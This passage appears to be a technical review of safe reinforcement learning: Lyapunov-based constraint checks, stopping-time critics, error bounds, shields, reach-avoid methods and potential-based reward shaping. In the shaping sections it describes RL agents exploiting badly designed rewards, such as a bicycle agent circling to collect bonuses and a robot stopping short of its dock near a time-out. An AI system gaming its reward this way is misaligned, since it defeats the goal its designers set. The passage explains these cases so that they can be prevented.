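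Q_D(x,a) = d(x) + Σ_x′ P(x′|x,a) Σ_a′ π_B(a′|x′) Q_D(x′,a′),

Q_T(x,a) = 1 + Σ_x′ P(x′|x,a) Σ_a′ π_B(a′|x′) Q_T(x′,a′),

with both equal to zero at the terminal state. The stopping-time critic needs no extra data, because the same recorded transitions train both networks. For each transition, the training target for Q_T is 1 plus the network's current estimate at the next state, averaged over the baseline's actions. The averaging matters because L describes the baseline's future, whereas the recorded transitions may come from older policies.

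The agent then reads both totals at the start state and calculates

ε = [d0 − Σ_a π_B(a|x_0) Q_D(x_0,a)] / Σ_a π_B(a|x_0) Q_T(x_0,a).

Since Q_L is the expected total of d + ε, and ε is the same at every step, it splits into

Q_L(x,a) = Q_D(x,a) + ε Q_T(x,a).

For the puddle robot at the door, the shortcut has Q_D = 2 and Q_T = 3, and the corridor has Q_D = 0 and Q_T = 6. With ε = 0.053, Q_L is 2.158 for the shortcut and 0.316 for the corridor. The difference is 1.842, as in the check above.

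With separate critics for d and the time to termination, a new ε only changes the weight on Q_T. A single network trained on d + ε would have to relearn its values in every round, because ε changes as the slack shrinks. Separating the critics this way works only if ε is the same in every state; otherwise, the agent would need a critic for the expected total of ε. The agent uses the learned time both to set ε and in the check, so errors in it affect both. The next section examines these effects.

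### Why the check has to count extra steps

It may look as though we could drop Q_T and require only

Σ_a [π(a|x) − π_B(a|x)] Q_D(x,a) ≤ ε.

A two-state problem shows what can go wrong. In state s, the baseline exits at once, so it has no safety cost and E[T] = 1. The alternative action takes the agent to state h, which has a safety cost of 0.05, and then back to s, where it chooses again. The budget is 0.05, so ε = 0.05/1 = 0.05. Suppose visiting h earns a reward, and let q be the probability that the agent goes there each time it is in s.

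Going to h once and then following the baseline adds 0.05 more safety cost than exiting. The check with Q_D alone is therefore 0.05q ≤ 0.05, which allows q = 1. This check assumes that the agent exits immediately after each visit to h, but an agent that always goes to h never exits, so its safety cost grows without limit. Even with a time-out of 200 steps, it would reach 5, a hundred times the budget.

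The full check with Q_L also counts the two steps that each visit adds, one in h and one back in s. A visit therefore costs 0.05 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.15 more than exiting, so 0.15q ≤ 0.05 and q can be at most 1/3. The agent then makes half a visit on average, for a true safety cost of 0.025. The budget would allow q = 1/2, and repeating the procedure approaches this value quickly, with q = 4/9 in the second round and 13/27 in the third.

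We can work out exactly what the check with Q_D alone guarantees. A policy that passes it may exceed the Lyapunov condition for L = D_πB by ε at each step. Adding these excesses up along the episode, as in the summation proof, gives

D_π(x_0) ≤ D_πB(x_0) + ε E_π[T],

where E_π[T] is the expected stopping time of the new policy. But we set ε by dividing the slack by the baseline's stopping time. If the new policy takes twice as long, this bound exceeds the budget by the full amount of the slack.

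The inequality shows why Sikchi and colleagues can leave out Q_T. In their setting every policy takes 1/(1 − γ) discounted steps, so the bound equals d0. Q_T is also unnecessary for fixed-length episodes if the state includes the step count. Even when episode lengths vary, the check with Q_D alone is safe for ε = slack/T_max, since no policy can take longer than T_max. In the loop example with a 200-step time-out, that smaller ε is 0.00025 and allows q = 0.005. The agent can therefore be safe without the stopping-time critic, but it has to make much smaller changes.

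To see how the full check treats time, let ΔD and ΔT be the extra safety cost and the extra steps to expect if the agent follows the new policy for one step and then returns to the baseline. The check becomes ΔD + ε ΔT ≤ ε, or

ΔD ≤ ε (1 − ΔT).

A change that shortens the episode can therefore add more than ε to the safety cost. A change that lengthens the episode by half a step can add at most ε/2, and one that lengthens it by more than a whole step must reduce the safety cost.

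Jeddi and colleagues overstate the effect of including Q_T when they write that it forces the agent to reach the terminal state in fewer actions. In the loop example, the permitted policy with q = 1/3 takes two steps on average, compared with one for the baseline. The time term also disappears once the baseline has used its whole budget, because ε is then zero.

A smoothed version of the policy update in Chow and colleagues' appendix shows the charge for time as a price. It adds a small bonus for randomness, with weight τ, and the best action probabilities are then proportional to

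exp( [Q(x,a) − λ(x) (Q_D(x,a) + ε Q_T(x,a))] / τ ),

where Q is the reward critic. Each state has its own multiplier λ(x), unlike the single λ of the Lagrangian method. λ(x) is the price of one unit of safety cost in that state, and λ(x)ε is the price of one extra expected step. It is zero if the best policy already passes the check, and otherwise it takes the value that makes the policy's average Q_L equal the baseline's average plus ε. The appendix prints this last condition as a sum of the three terms set equal to zero, which is a sign error. All three are non-negative, so the printed equation has no solution unless they are all zero.

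### A long safe route and a short risky one

The size of ε and the choice of states that receive it both matter. Suppose an agent can reach its goal by a safe detour that takes 10 steps or by a shortcut that takes 4. The first state of the shortcut has a safety cost of 1, and all other states have a cost of 0. The budget is 0.5, so the best policy takes the shortcut with probability 1/2. The baseline always takes the detour.

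The slack is 0.5 and the baseline takes 10 steps, so the constant is ε = 0.05. After the first step, the detour has nine steps left and L = 0.45. The shortcut has three steps left, one of them costly, and L = 1 + 3 × 0.05 = 1.15. The check at the start is p × 0.7 ≤ 0.05, which allows p up to 1/14. In later rounds the slack is 0.5 − p and the expected stopping time is 10 − 6p. Substituting these into the check shows that p can increase by (0.5 − p)/7, so each round closes 1/7 of the gap to the optimum.

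If we instead put all the slack at the start, ε is 0.5 there and zero everywhere else. L is 0 on the detour and 1 at the first state of the shortcut. The check is p ≤ 0.5, and the agent reaches the best policy in one round.

The step-wise rule from the first section, which limits the next step's expected safety cost to d0/T_max, does not use a baseline at all. If the start state is free, adding up the limits gives

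D_π(x_0) ≤ (d0/T_max) × E_π[T] ≤ d0.

Like the bound for the check with Q_D alone, this bound is a limit per step multiplied by the new policy's number of steps. It would fail in the same way if we replaced T_max with the baseline's expected stopping time. In the loop example, that replacement would set the limit at 0.05 and allow the agent to visit h forever.

No route in this example takes more than 10 steps, so we can use T_max = 10. This sets the limit at 0.05, so the agent can take the shortcut with probability at most 0.05, which uses a tenth of its budget. Nine of the ten steps on the detour carry no risk, but the rule cannot transfer their unused allowance to the one step where it would help. Running the procedure again changes nothing, because the limit does not depend on the current policy.

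The table shows the highest permitted probability of taking the shortcut under each rule.

| Rule | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All slack at the start | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Constant ε = slack / E[T] | 0.071 | 0.269 | 0.393 |
| Constant ε = slack / 10 | 0.071 | 0.251 | 0.364 |
| Constant ε = slack / 200 | 0.003 | 0.013 | 0.025 |
| Step-wise limit d0 / 10 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

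Dividing by a tight horizon bound of 10 slows convergence only slightly. It matches dividing by the expected stopping time in the first round, then falls behind as the agent takes the shortcut more often and its episodes get shorter. Dividing by a generic time-out of 200 is much slower, and the agent needs about 137 rounds to get halfway to the optimum. Every version with a constant ε still approaches 1/2, because each round redistributes the remaining slack.

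Averaging the checks also moves slack to where it is useful. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* does this because a problem with infinitely many states would otherwise need infinitely many checks. It requires only that the average of ΔD over sampled states be at most ε. The paper shows that, with the discounted constant, this is the constraint used by Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017. In the two-route example, the baseline visits ten states, and ΔD is p at the start and zero in the others. The average is therefore p/10, and keeping it at or below 0.05 allows p = 1/2 in one round.

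However, the safety proof does not hold for the averaged check, because the check weights states by how often the baseline visits them, and the new policy may visit risky states more often. In the loop example, the averaged check allows q = 1 even with discounting. With γ = 0.99, the agent's discounted safety cost is then about 2.5, fifty times the budget. CPO also limits how far each update can move the policy, which keeps the new policy's state visits similar to the baseline's.

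### Choosing a different auxiliary cost for each state

The largest-sum rule in safe policy iteration chooses ε(x) separately for each state. Chow and colleagues write it as a linear programme:

maximise Σ_x ε(x)

subject to Σ_x N(x) ε(x) ≤ d0 − D_πB(x_0) and ε(x) ≥ 0,

where N(x) is the expected number of times the baseline visits x in an episode. If we require ε to be constant, the sum of N(x) is E[T], and we get back the slack divided by the expected stopping time.

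Without that requirement, all the slack goes to the least-visited state, as the previous section explained:

ε(x_min) = (d0 − D_πB(x_0)) / N(x_min).

That left the puddle robot's policy unchanged. In the two-route example, the baseline never enters the shortcut, so N(x) is zero there and the formula divides by zero. We can raise ε on the shortcut without limit and use no slack, so the linear programme has no maximum. Chow and colleagues say that it always has a solution because ε = 0 satisfies the constraint, but this only proves that a permitted choice exists, not that there is a largest one.

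Suppose we avoid the division by zero by setting ε to some finite number M at the first state of the shortcut. This uses no slack, so we can still put the full 0.5 at the start. L at the first state of the shortcut is now 1 + M, and the check at the start becomes

p × (1 + M) ≤ 0.5.

With M = 0, the agent can take the shortcut at most half the time. The limit falls to 1/4 with M = 1 and to 1/20 with M = 9. If we leave nothing at the start, as the linear programme's objective favours, the right side is zero and the agent can never take the shortcut.

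This contradicts Chow and colleagues' reason for maximising ε, which is that a larger ε gives a larger set of policies and so a better chance of including the optimal one. Sikchi and colleagues repeat the claim. But besides affecting the check at x, raising ε(x) raises L at x and at every state from which the baseline can reach x. Actions that lead to those states are then assigned a higher cost, so the checks at earlier states become stricter. The claim holds for a state that the agent cannot return to, such as the start in this example, where raising ε loosens the check and leaves all the others unchanged.

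A larger ε can shrink the set even if ε is constant, because raising ε loosens the check ΔD ≤ ε(1 − ΔT) only if ΔT is below 1. For example, a robot may be able to exit at once or first collect a parcel, which takes three extra steps and has no safety cost. With ε = 0, the robot can always collect the parcel, since ΔD is zero. With any positive ε, the check becomes 3q ≤ 1, where q is the probability of collecting the parcel, so the robot can collect it at most a third of the time. It then needs three rounds to reach the policy of always collecting the parcel, which was harmless from the beginning. One remedy is to try several values of ε, including zero, and keep the best policy that passes every check for at least one of them. The safety proof applies to each resulting L separately.

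Chow and colleagues' proof that the permitted set contains an optimal policy assumes a baseline close to that policy, and the condition is very strict. They use the upper bound from Lemma 1 as the auxiliary cost and require, among other things, that it be no more than slack/T_max in any state. The total variation distance between the optimal policy and the baseline must then satisfy

D_TV ≤ slack / (2 T_max² D_max).

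In the two-route example this is 0.5/200 = 0.0025, but the actual distance at the start is 0.5. The baseline would have to be 200 times closer to the optimal policy for the theorem to apply.

Lemma 1 is a better guide to how ε should be distributed across states. Its exact formula gives zero wherever the optimal policy and the baseline assign the same action probabilities. In the two-route example, ε is 0.5 in the start state and zero in every other state. The linear programme does not account for this, because its objective weights ε equally in all states, including those where the agent has only one action.

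We rarely know in advance where the optimal policy will differ from the baseline, and a wrong guess can waste the slack. Suppose the agent in the two-route example had to take one step before choosing its route. Putting all the slack at the start would then give it to a state where the agent has no choice, and the agent could never take the shortcut. A constant ε would still let the agent take the shortcut with probability 1/16 in the first round.

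## When the Lyapunov bound stays valid

The Lyapunov method can guarantee safety, meaning that each new policy stays within the budget, and optimality, meaning that the permitted policies include the best one. The safety guarantee holds under mild conditions and degrades gradually when the learned quantities are wrong, but the optimality guarantee requires conditions so strict that they fail in almost every problem where the budget matters.

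### What safety requires

The safety proof needs a function L that is never negative, has L(x_0) ≤ d0, and satisfies the Lyapunov condition in every state the new policy can reach. We can build such a function from a baseline policy that stays within the budget.

Suppose the puddle robot instead starts from a baseline that takes the shortcut on 40% of trips. Its expected safety cost is 0.8, so its slack is −0.3. Dividing by its expected stopping time of 4.8 steps gives ε = −0.0625. In the corridor the robot has only one action, so the left side of the check is 0 and the right side is −0.0625, which means no policy passes. The robot first has to bring its safety cost below 0.5 by some other method, and it has no safety guarantee until then.

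If L takes negative values, it can fail to bound the true cost. Suppose an agent incurs a safety cost of 1 in state h, then moves to state w and stays there forever at no further cost. If L(h) = 0 and L(w) = −1, the condition holds in both states, because 1 − 1 = 0 in h and 0 − 1 = −1 in w. L(h) then gives an upper bound of 0 on the cost from h, but the true cost is 1. This can only happen if an episode may last forever, because with a time-out L must return to zero at the end of the episode.

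The condition also has to hold in states that the baseline never visits. A robot that always takes the corridor collects no data in the puddle. If it skips the check there, it could adopt a policy that enters the puddle rarely but stays for a long time.

### Policies that never stop

Because the safety proof does not depend on Chow and colleagues' horizon bound, the check can approve a policy that never finishes its task.

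Suppose the puddle robot can also wait at the door at no safety cost. Waiting leaves it at the door, so the Lyapunov condition becomes 0 + L(S) ≤ L(S), which is true for any L. The robot can therefore wait forever without violating the condition or incurring any safety cost.

If each waiting step earns a reward of 1, safe policy iteration with a constant ε chooses this policy in the first round. Waiting once and then following the baseline scores 1 − 5.7 = −4.7, while the best permitted mixture of the two routes scores −5.61. The new baseline has no safety cost, so the slack is the full 0.5, but its expected stopping time is infinite, so ε falls to zero. L is then zero at the door, so the check rules out the shortcut completely, even though the robot's entire safety budget is unused. With a time-out of 200 steps, ε would be positive but only 0.0025.

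We can prevent this by requiring L to fall by at least δ > 0 at each step:

d(x) + Σ_a π(a|x) Σ_x′ P(x′|x,a) L(x′) ≤ L(x) − δ.

Adding up the inequalities along the episode now gives

D_π(x_0) + δ E_π[T] ≤ L(x_0) ≤ d0,

and therefore E_π[T] ≤ d0/δ. Waiting forever fails the new condition, because L(S) is not less than or equal to L(S) − δ.

By the same inequality, the new policy's slack is at least δ E_π[T]. When this policy becomes the baseline, the constant ε is at least δ, so the baseline meets the stricter condition and the next round can go ahead. The drawback is that the agent can never use the last δ E_π[T] of its budget. With δ = 0.01, the puddle robot's expected stopping time can't exceed 50 steps, and its probability of taking the shortcut is at most 0.223 instead of 0.25.

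### How close the baseline must be for optimality

To prove that the candidates include an optimal policy, Chow and colleagues use the upper bound from Lemma 1, here called ε*(x), as the auxiliary cost. The baseline takes at most T_max steps, so its expected total of ε* is at most T_max times the largest ε*. Keeping this bound within the slack gives the limit from the previous section, D_TV ≤ slack / (2 T_max² D_max).

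The planning experiments in the paper use a budget of 5, a horizon of 200 steps and a maximum cost of 1. Even a baseline with no safety cost has a slack of only 5, so the limit is 5/80,000, or 1/16,000. In each state, the baseline and the optimal policy may differ in at most that fraction of their probability.

The limit also implies something that the paper does not mention. By Lemma 1, the optimal policy's safety cost exceeds the baseline's by the baseline's expected total of the exact ε. Without the unnecessary factor of 2, the exact ε is at most T_max D_max D_TV. Hence

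D_π*(x_0) − D_πB(x_0) ≤ T_max² D_max max D_TV ≤ slack/2.

The optimal policy must therefore leave at least half of the slack unused. But an optimal policy that stays below the budget would remain optimal even if the budget were removed. If a riskier policy earned more, the agent could follow it in a small share of episodes and earn more without exceeding the budget. So the theorem applies only if the budget doesn't affect the best achievable reward, or if the baseline is already optimal. It can't apply to the puddle robot, whose best policy uses the whole budget, unless the robot starts with that policy.

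The optimal policy must also pass the check, which leads to the other half of the closeness assumption. Let u = L − D_π*, the amount by which L exceeds the optimal policy's safety cost. The optimal policy passes if u does not rise in expectation when the agent follows it. Under the baseline, u falls by ε*(x) − ε(x) at each step. Switching to the optimal policy changes the expected next u by at most 2 D_TV(x) times the largest value of u. Comparing the two amounts gives a sufficient condition:

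D_TV ≤ (1 / 2T_max) × (T_max D_max − D̄) / (T_max D_max + D̄),

where D̄ is the highest expected safety cost that any policy can incur from any state. If some policy can incur the maximum cost at every step until the time-out, then D̄ = T_max D_max and the right side is zero. The baseline and the optimal policy must then be identical in every state. A robot that could choose to sit in the puddle would be enough to cause this, even if no sensible policy ever did so.

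The second problem is easy to fix because the proof uses only the highest cost under the optimal policy. Replacing D̄ with that cost would remove the dependence on absurd policies, but the limit of half the slack would remain.

### How errors add up

In practice the agent learns L from data, and the check is slightly wrong. Suppose a policy violates the Lyapunov condition by at most η in each state. Each step then adds up to η to the summation proof, which gives

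D_π(x_0) ≤ L(x_0) + η E_π[T].

An error of 0.01 per step adds at most 0.06 to the bound over six steps but 2 over 200 steps, and a policy that never stops has no bound. Requiring L to fall by δ at each step also helps here. If δ is at least the error η, the required fall offsets the error, and the original bound of L(x_0) holds.

Critic errors matter less when the policy changes little. If the learned Q_L is within e of the true value for every action, the left side of the check is wrong by at most 2e D_TV(π‖π_B). If the policy moves 5% of its probability to other actions, a critic error of 0.1 causes an error of at most 0.01 in the check.

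An error in the stopping time is different because it also changes ε. Take a budget of 5 and a baseline with a safety cost of 2 and a true expected stopping time of 60 steps. If the agent believes that the time is 40 steps, it sets ε to 3/40 = 0.075 instead of 0.05. Charging 0.075 for 60 steps gives

L(x_0) = 2 + 60 × 0.075 = 6.5,

so the bound exceeds the budget by 1.5. Overestimating the time is safe but wasteful. With an estimate of 80 steps, L(x_0) would be 4.25. If the agent instead underestimates the baseline's safety cost by 1, the bound rises by exactly 1.

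That calculation assumes that only the estimate at the start state is wrong. If the stopping-time critic is too low by a third everywhere, the two uses of time in the check behave differently. The charge for each extra step is 0.075 × 2/3 = 0.05, which is correct, but the allowance on the right side is still 0.075. Each step can therefore exceed the correct condition by 0.025, and

D_π(x_0) ≤ 5 + 0.025 E_π[T].

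This is 6.5 again if the new policy takes 60 steps, but 7 if it takes 80.

Chow and colleagues suggest a partial update, π_{k+1} = (1 − α)π_k + απ′, to make learning more stable. It can also restore the guarantee. The old policy satisfies the condition with a margin of ε, and the proposed policy π′ violates it by at most η. Their mixture satisfies it if αη ≤ (1 − α)ε, or

α ≤ ε / (ε + η).

In the last example, ε = 0.05 and η = 0.025, so the agent can safely move two thirds of the way to the proposed policy. But η is unknown in practice, so the agent has to choose α by estimating how wrong its critics might be. Chow and colleagues claim safety during training for the neural-network version only if the approximation errors are low.

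### A bound that depends on critic accuracy

*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) includes the critic's error in its safety bound. Its algorithm, ProSh, adds the remaining budget to the state. At each step, the agent proposes a probability for each action and a budget for the steps after that action. A backup critic estimates the lowest discounted safety cost that any policy could achieve after each action.

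A filter called a shield then corrects the proposal. It raises each action's budget to at least the backup critic's estimate. If the discounted average now exceeds the remaining budget, the shield moves probability to the action with the lowest estimated cost until the average is within the budget. If that action's estimated cost is still too high, the agent takes it anyway.

Let Δ be the backup critic's largest error over all states and actions. The expected discounted safety cost is then at most

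d0 + 2Δ/(1 − γ),

provided that the starting budget covers the estimated minimum cost. This has the same form as the bound with η, with an error of 2Δ per step and 1/(1 − γ) steps. The proof in the appendix gives d0/γ instead of d0 as the first term, which is a small difference when γ is close to 1.

The second term can be large. The experiments use γ = 0.995, so the term equals 400Δ. With a budget of 10, a critic error of 0.1 raises the bound to about 50. The agent also can't calculate Δ while it learns, because that would require the true minimum costs. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues list cases in which Δ tends to zero, such as tabular Q-learning with enough exploration, but these results describe the end of training and give little information about Δ at the beginning.

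Exploration weakens the bound further. If a random action replaces the agent's choice with probability ξ, the expected cost rises by at most

ξ c_max / [(1 − γ)(1 − (1 − ξ)γ)],

where c_max is the maximum cost per step. With γ = 0.995, c_max = 1 and ξ = 0.01, this is about 134, far above a budget of 10. The implementation also adds Gaussian noise to every action, whereas the theorem gives a useful bound only if most actions have no noise.

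ProSh doesn't need a baseline that already meets the budget, because it learns its backup policy. But its proof of near-optimality covers only deterministic environments. After a random transition, ProSh gives every possible next state the same surplus above its estimated minimum cost. Suppose a robot with a budget of 0.5 has an even chance of starting at the dock or at the door of the puddle route. Ignoring discounting, ProSh gives it a budget of 0.5 in both places, so at the door it can take the shortcut a quarter of the time. Since the robot needs no budget at the dock, the best policy would give it a budget of 1 at the door, which would let it take the shortcut half the time.

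### The simpler check for deterministic environments

Mhamed and Gu propose a looser test, with the larger of d0 and D_πB(x) on the right side, that avoids estimating ε. Unsafe policies can pass it, as in the ten-room example, but Mhamed and Gu claim only that an optimal policy also passes.

If the environment and the optimal policy are both deterministic, the policy follows a single path and visits each state on it with probability 1. The probability of being in state x is at most d0/L(x), as shown earlier, so L(x) ≤ d0 everywhere on the path. L is at least as large as the baseline's safety cost, so that cost is also at most d0 along the path, which is small enough for the optimal policy to pass.

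A limit on expected cost can require a randomised policy even in a deterministic environment. Mhamed and Gu start by inferring that such an environment has a deterministic optimal policy, which is not true in general. In the earlier example with a 10-step detour and a risky 4-step shortcut, every transition is deterministic, but the best policy takes each route half the time.

The test can reject the best policy when that policy randomises. Suppose the agent can take a clean 10-step route or walk to a junction with two lanes. Taking the muddy lane makes the whole trip 4 steps with a safety cost of 1, and taking the clean lane makes it 12 steps with no safety cost. With a budget of 0.5, the best policy walks to the junction half the time and always takes the muddy lane from there, averaging 7 steps. If the baseline always avoids mud, the test at the junction compares 1 with max(0.5, 0) and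 rejects taking the muddy lane with certainty. The best policy that passes always walks to the junction and takes each lane half the time, averaging 8 steps.

This example is consistent with the formal result, because Mhamed and Gu also assume that the optimal policy passes Chow and colleagues' check with ε*. By the argument about half the slack, this assumption excludes problems where the budget matters, except those where the baseline already has the same cost as the optimal policy. When the budget doesn't matter, a deterministic optimal policy exists. The simplification is therefore proved only where the agent has little need for a safety constraint.

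### What the bound says about single episodes

Even an exact bound on expected cost allows some very bad episodes. A policy that incurs a cost of 50 in one episode out of 100, and nothing in the others, meets a budget of 0.5. Markov's inequality limits how common such episodes can be. If C is the total safety cost of an episode, then for any k > 0

P(C ≥ k) ≤ E[C]/k ≤ d0/k.

With a budget of 0.5, at most 10% of episodes can have a cost of 5 or more. For the puddle robot's best policy the true figure is 1.6%, but the policy with rare costs of 50 reaches the inequality's limit exactly at k = 50. We can also use the inequality to choose a budget. Setting d0 just under 0.05 keeps the probability of a cost of 5 or more below 1%.

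If a single large cost is unacceptable, a limit on the total is the wrong constraint. Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, limit the highest cost in any state that the policy can reach. Since that peak is hard to calculate, they replace it with a recursive estimate:

V(x) = (1 − γ) d(x) + γ max{ d(x), E[V(x′)] }.

They say the two constraints are equivalent in deterministic problems, but this also requires γ = 1, because discounting shrinks later costs. With random transitions, taking the average inside the maximum can understate a rare, high cost. For example, if a harmless state leads to a final state of cost 10 with probability 0.1, and otherwise to safety, the estimate with γ = 1 is 1, although the true peak is 10.

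Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also prove that the Lagrangian method may miss the optimum for this constraint, even with two states. This happens because the peak, unlike the expected total, is not a linear function of how often the agent visits each state.

Discounting causes a similar problem for limits on total cost. With γ = 0.99, an agent that incurs a cost of 0.05 per step forever has a discounted cost of 5, although its undiscounted cost grows without limit. If episodes last at most 200 steps, the undiscounted cost can be up to 7.4 times the discounted one (1/0.99^199 ≈ 7.4), so a discounted budget of 5 guarantees only that the undiscounted cost stays below about 37.

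### Stopping times in reach-avoid problems

A reach-avoid problem asks the agent to reach a goal without first entering an unsafe state. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) requires the agent to succeed with at least a given probability while minimising a running cost such as battery use. The method starts with a function v that equals 1 at the goal, 0 in unsafe states, and γ times its expected next value everywhere else. An episode that reaches the goal in T steps therefore contributes γ^T to the expected value v, and a failed episode contributes zero. Because γ^T is at most 1, v is a lower bound on the probability of success.

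The bound weakens as the stopping time grows. With γ = 0.99, an agent that is certain to succeed after 200 steps has v = 0.13. If the task requires a success probability of 0.5, an agent that is certain to succeed still fails the check if it needs 69 or more steps.

Pan and colleagues correct for this with a compensation factor φ, the average of γ^T over the agent's successful episodes, which it learns as it trains. Dividing v by the exact φ gives the exact probability of success. But if the agent learns φ = 0.10 when the true value is 0.134, it estimates a success probability of 0.40 as 0.54. The corrected value is therefore no longer a guaranteed lower bound, as the paper acknowledges. The dangerous mistake here is overestimating the time, the opposite of the dangerous mistake with Chow and colleagues' ε.

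For training, the paper replaces v with a function that gives the agent more feedback before it reaches the goal. This function subtracts for failures instead of counting them as zero. If the next step leads to the goal with probability 0.6 and to an unsafe state with probability 0.4, the estimate is 0.2γ. Here φ = γ, so dividing by φ removes the discount but not the subtraction for failures, and the result is 0.2, well below the true probability of 0.6.

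*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) uses a stopping time to combine reward and safety in one value function. Each state has a safety margin g(x), which is negative in failure states. The agent collects reward up to the stopping time and then receives a value based on its future safety margin. The objective uses the stopping time that makes this total smallest, so a policy can't score well by collecting a high reward before failing.

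In this method, discounting errs on the unsafe side. Without disturbances, the safety value of a fixed policy satisfies

V(x) = (1 − γ) g(x) + γ min{ g(x), E[V(x′)] },

and a state counts as safe if V(x) ≥ 0. Suppose the margin is 1 until the agent fails after n steps, when it becomes −1 permanently. The equation gives V = 1 − 2γ^n at the start. With γ = 0.99, this is positive for n = 69, so a state from which failure is certain counts as safe. Pan and colleagues' bound is cautious because it discounts successes, whereas this value is optimistic because it discounts failures.

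Rao and colleagues therefore identify the safe set only in the limit as γ approaches 1. Their safety result also applies only after learning has converged, whereas an exact Lyapunov check covers every policy the agent runs during learning.

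## Potential-based shaping of costs and rewards

Like the Lyapunov check, potential-based shaping compares a function of the state before and after each step, but it adds the change to the reward or the safety cost.

Extra rewards can speed up learning, but they can also teach the wrong behaviour. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles around its starting point, as Klassen (2016) recounts in lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Suppose each step carries a penalty of 1 and each step towards the goal also earns a bonus of 3. One step forward and one step back then earn 2 − 1 = 1, and the agent can repeat them forever. If a step back also loses the bonus of 3, the pair earns −2, so circling reduces the agent's total reward.

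### The shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), whose paper the slides present, turned this remedy into a theorem. Take any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and replace the reward r(x,a) with

r(x,a) + γΦ(x′) − Φ(x),

where γ is the problem's own discount factor, or 1 if it has none. The new problem has the same optimal policies as the old one, whatever the transition probabilities.

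To prove this, we add up the extra terms over an episode of T steps:

Σ_{t=0}^{T−1} γ^t [γΦ(x_{t+1}) − Φ(x_t)] = γ^T Φ(x_T) − Φ(x_0).

The potential of each state along the way appears twice, once with a plus sign when the agent enters the state and once with a minus sign when it leaves, so only the two ends remain. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare this to potential energy in physics, where the energy needed to move between two points does not depend on the path. The final term is zero if Φ is zero at the terminal state. It also vanishes if the episode never ends, γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. In both cases the value of every policy changes by the same amount:

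V′_π(x) = V_π(x) − Φ(x).

The ranking of all policies therefore stays the same, and a nearly optimal policy remains exactly as close to the optimum as before.

Suppose the potential is the puddle robot's best expected reward from each state, ignoring safety. Then Φ(S) = −3 at the door, Φ(H) = −2 in the puddle, and the potential is −5 after the first move along the corridor. With shaping, entering the puddle earns −1 − 2 + 3 = 0, the first corridor move earns −1 − 5 + 3 = −3, and the remaining corridor moves earn 0. The corridor's whole three-point disadvantage appears in the reward for the first move, whereas without shaping the robot would have to finish the trip to observe it.

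We rarely know these values in advance, so *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) uses the agent's current value estimate as the potential and updates it during learning. The paper proves that this method converges for problems with few enough states to store a separate value for each.

Ng and colleagues also showed the theorem's converse, that any added reward that is not a potential difference can lead to a suboptimal policy in some problem. Jenner and colleagues prove that this remains true even if we know that certain transitions are impossible. Their proof requires that, whenever a state has two possible successors, different actions can lead to them.

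### Shaping the reward of a constrained problem

If we shape only the reward of a CMDP, each policy's safety cost stays the same, so the same policies meet the budget. Shaping changes all their expected rewards by −Φ(x_0), so the best policy within the budget is still the best. This includes randomised policies such as the puddle robot's 1-in-4 mixture. If the start state is random, the change is the average of −Φ(x_0), which doesn't depend on the policy. The Lagrange multiplier also stays the same. The robot's two routes still tie at λ = 1.5, because shaping adds the same constant to both.

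The proof requires the shaping term to use the same discount as the reward. Suppose the robot's reward is undiscounted but a programmer uses γ = 0.99 in the shaping term, with Φ = −100 everywhere except at the dock, where it is 0. Each move that does not reach the dock then gains −99 + 100 = 1, which cancels its reward of −1. The last move earns −1 + 100 = 99. Every route to the dock is therefore worth 99, so the robot has no incentive to take a shorter one.

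### Why time-outs break the theorem

The potential must also be zero wherever an episode ends. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two terminal states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, while the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a state with zero potential, the shaped rewards are 1000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the first terminal state whenever γ exceeds 10/99. With zero potential at both terminal states, the rewards return to 0 and 100.

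Omitting the shaping term on the last step, as Grześ had proposed earlier, is not enough because the sum then ends with the potential of the second-last state, which can also differ between policies.

A time-out makes the agent's current state terminal. Suppose a robot is one move from its dock, with five steps left before a time-out. The potential is 10 at the robot's position and zero at the dock, there is no discount, and each step earns −1. Docking gives a shaped total of −1 + 0 − 10 = −11. Waiting for the time-out gives −5 + 10 − 10 = −5, so the robot learns to stop just short of the dock. If we set the potential to zero when the time-out occurs, waiting gives −15 and docking is better again.

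Grześ points out that the same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it. But the shaped reward then depends on the time step, so the agent needs to know how many steps remain. Some learners instead treat a time-out as an interruption and add an estimate of the value beyond it. The last state should then keep its potential, because the estimate V′ = V − Φ already subtracts it.

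Berducci and Grosu (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, apply reward shaping to tasks with requirements of different importance. In one task, a cart has to reach a target while balancing a pole and avoiding a hanging obstacle. The safety requirements become cost limits, and only the target and comfort requirements, such as keeping the pole nearly upright, enter the potential. Each requirement gets a score between 0 and 1, with 1 meaning satisfied. For a target score u and comfort scores c_1, …, c_n, their potential simplifies to

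Ψ(x) = u (1 + c_1 + … + c_n).

Because u multiplies the comfort scores, comfort affects Ψ more as the cart approaches its target. With one comfort requirement, halving a perfect comfort score lowers Ψ by 0.25 when u = 0.5 and by 0.5 at the target.

Berducci and Grosu state as a corollary that an optimal policy for the shaped CMDP is also optimal for the original. They justify this by noting that Ψ depends only on the current state, but they don't require Ψ to be zero at the end of an episode. Their episodes can end when the agent reaches the goal, runs out of time, or commits a safety violation. The corollary therefore holds only if Ψ = 0 in the final absorbing state or the shaping terms continue after the agent enters it. Otherwise, the agent could keep a potential of almost 2 by ending an episode near the target, while a step into the target area earns only 1.

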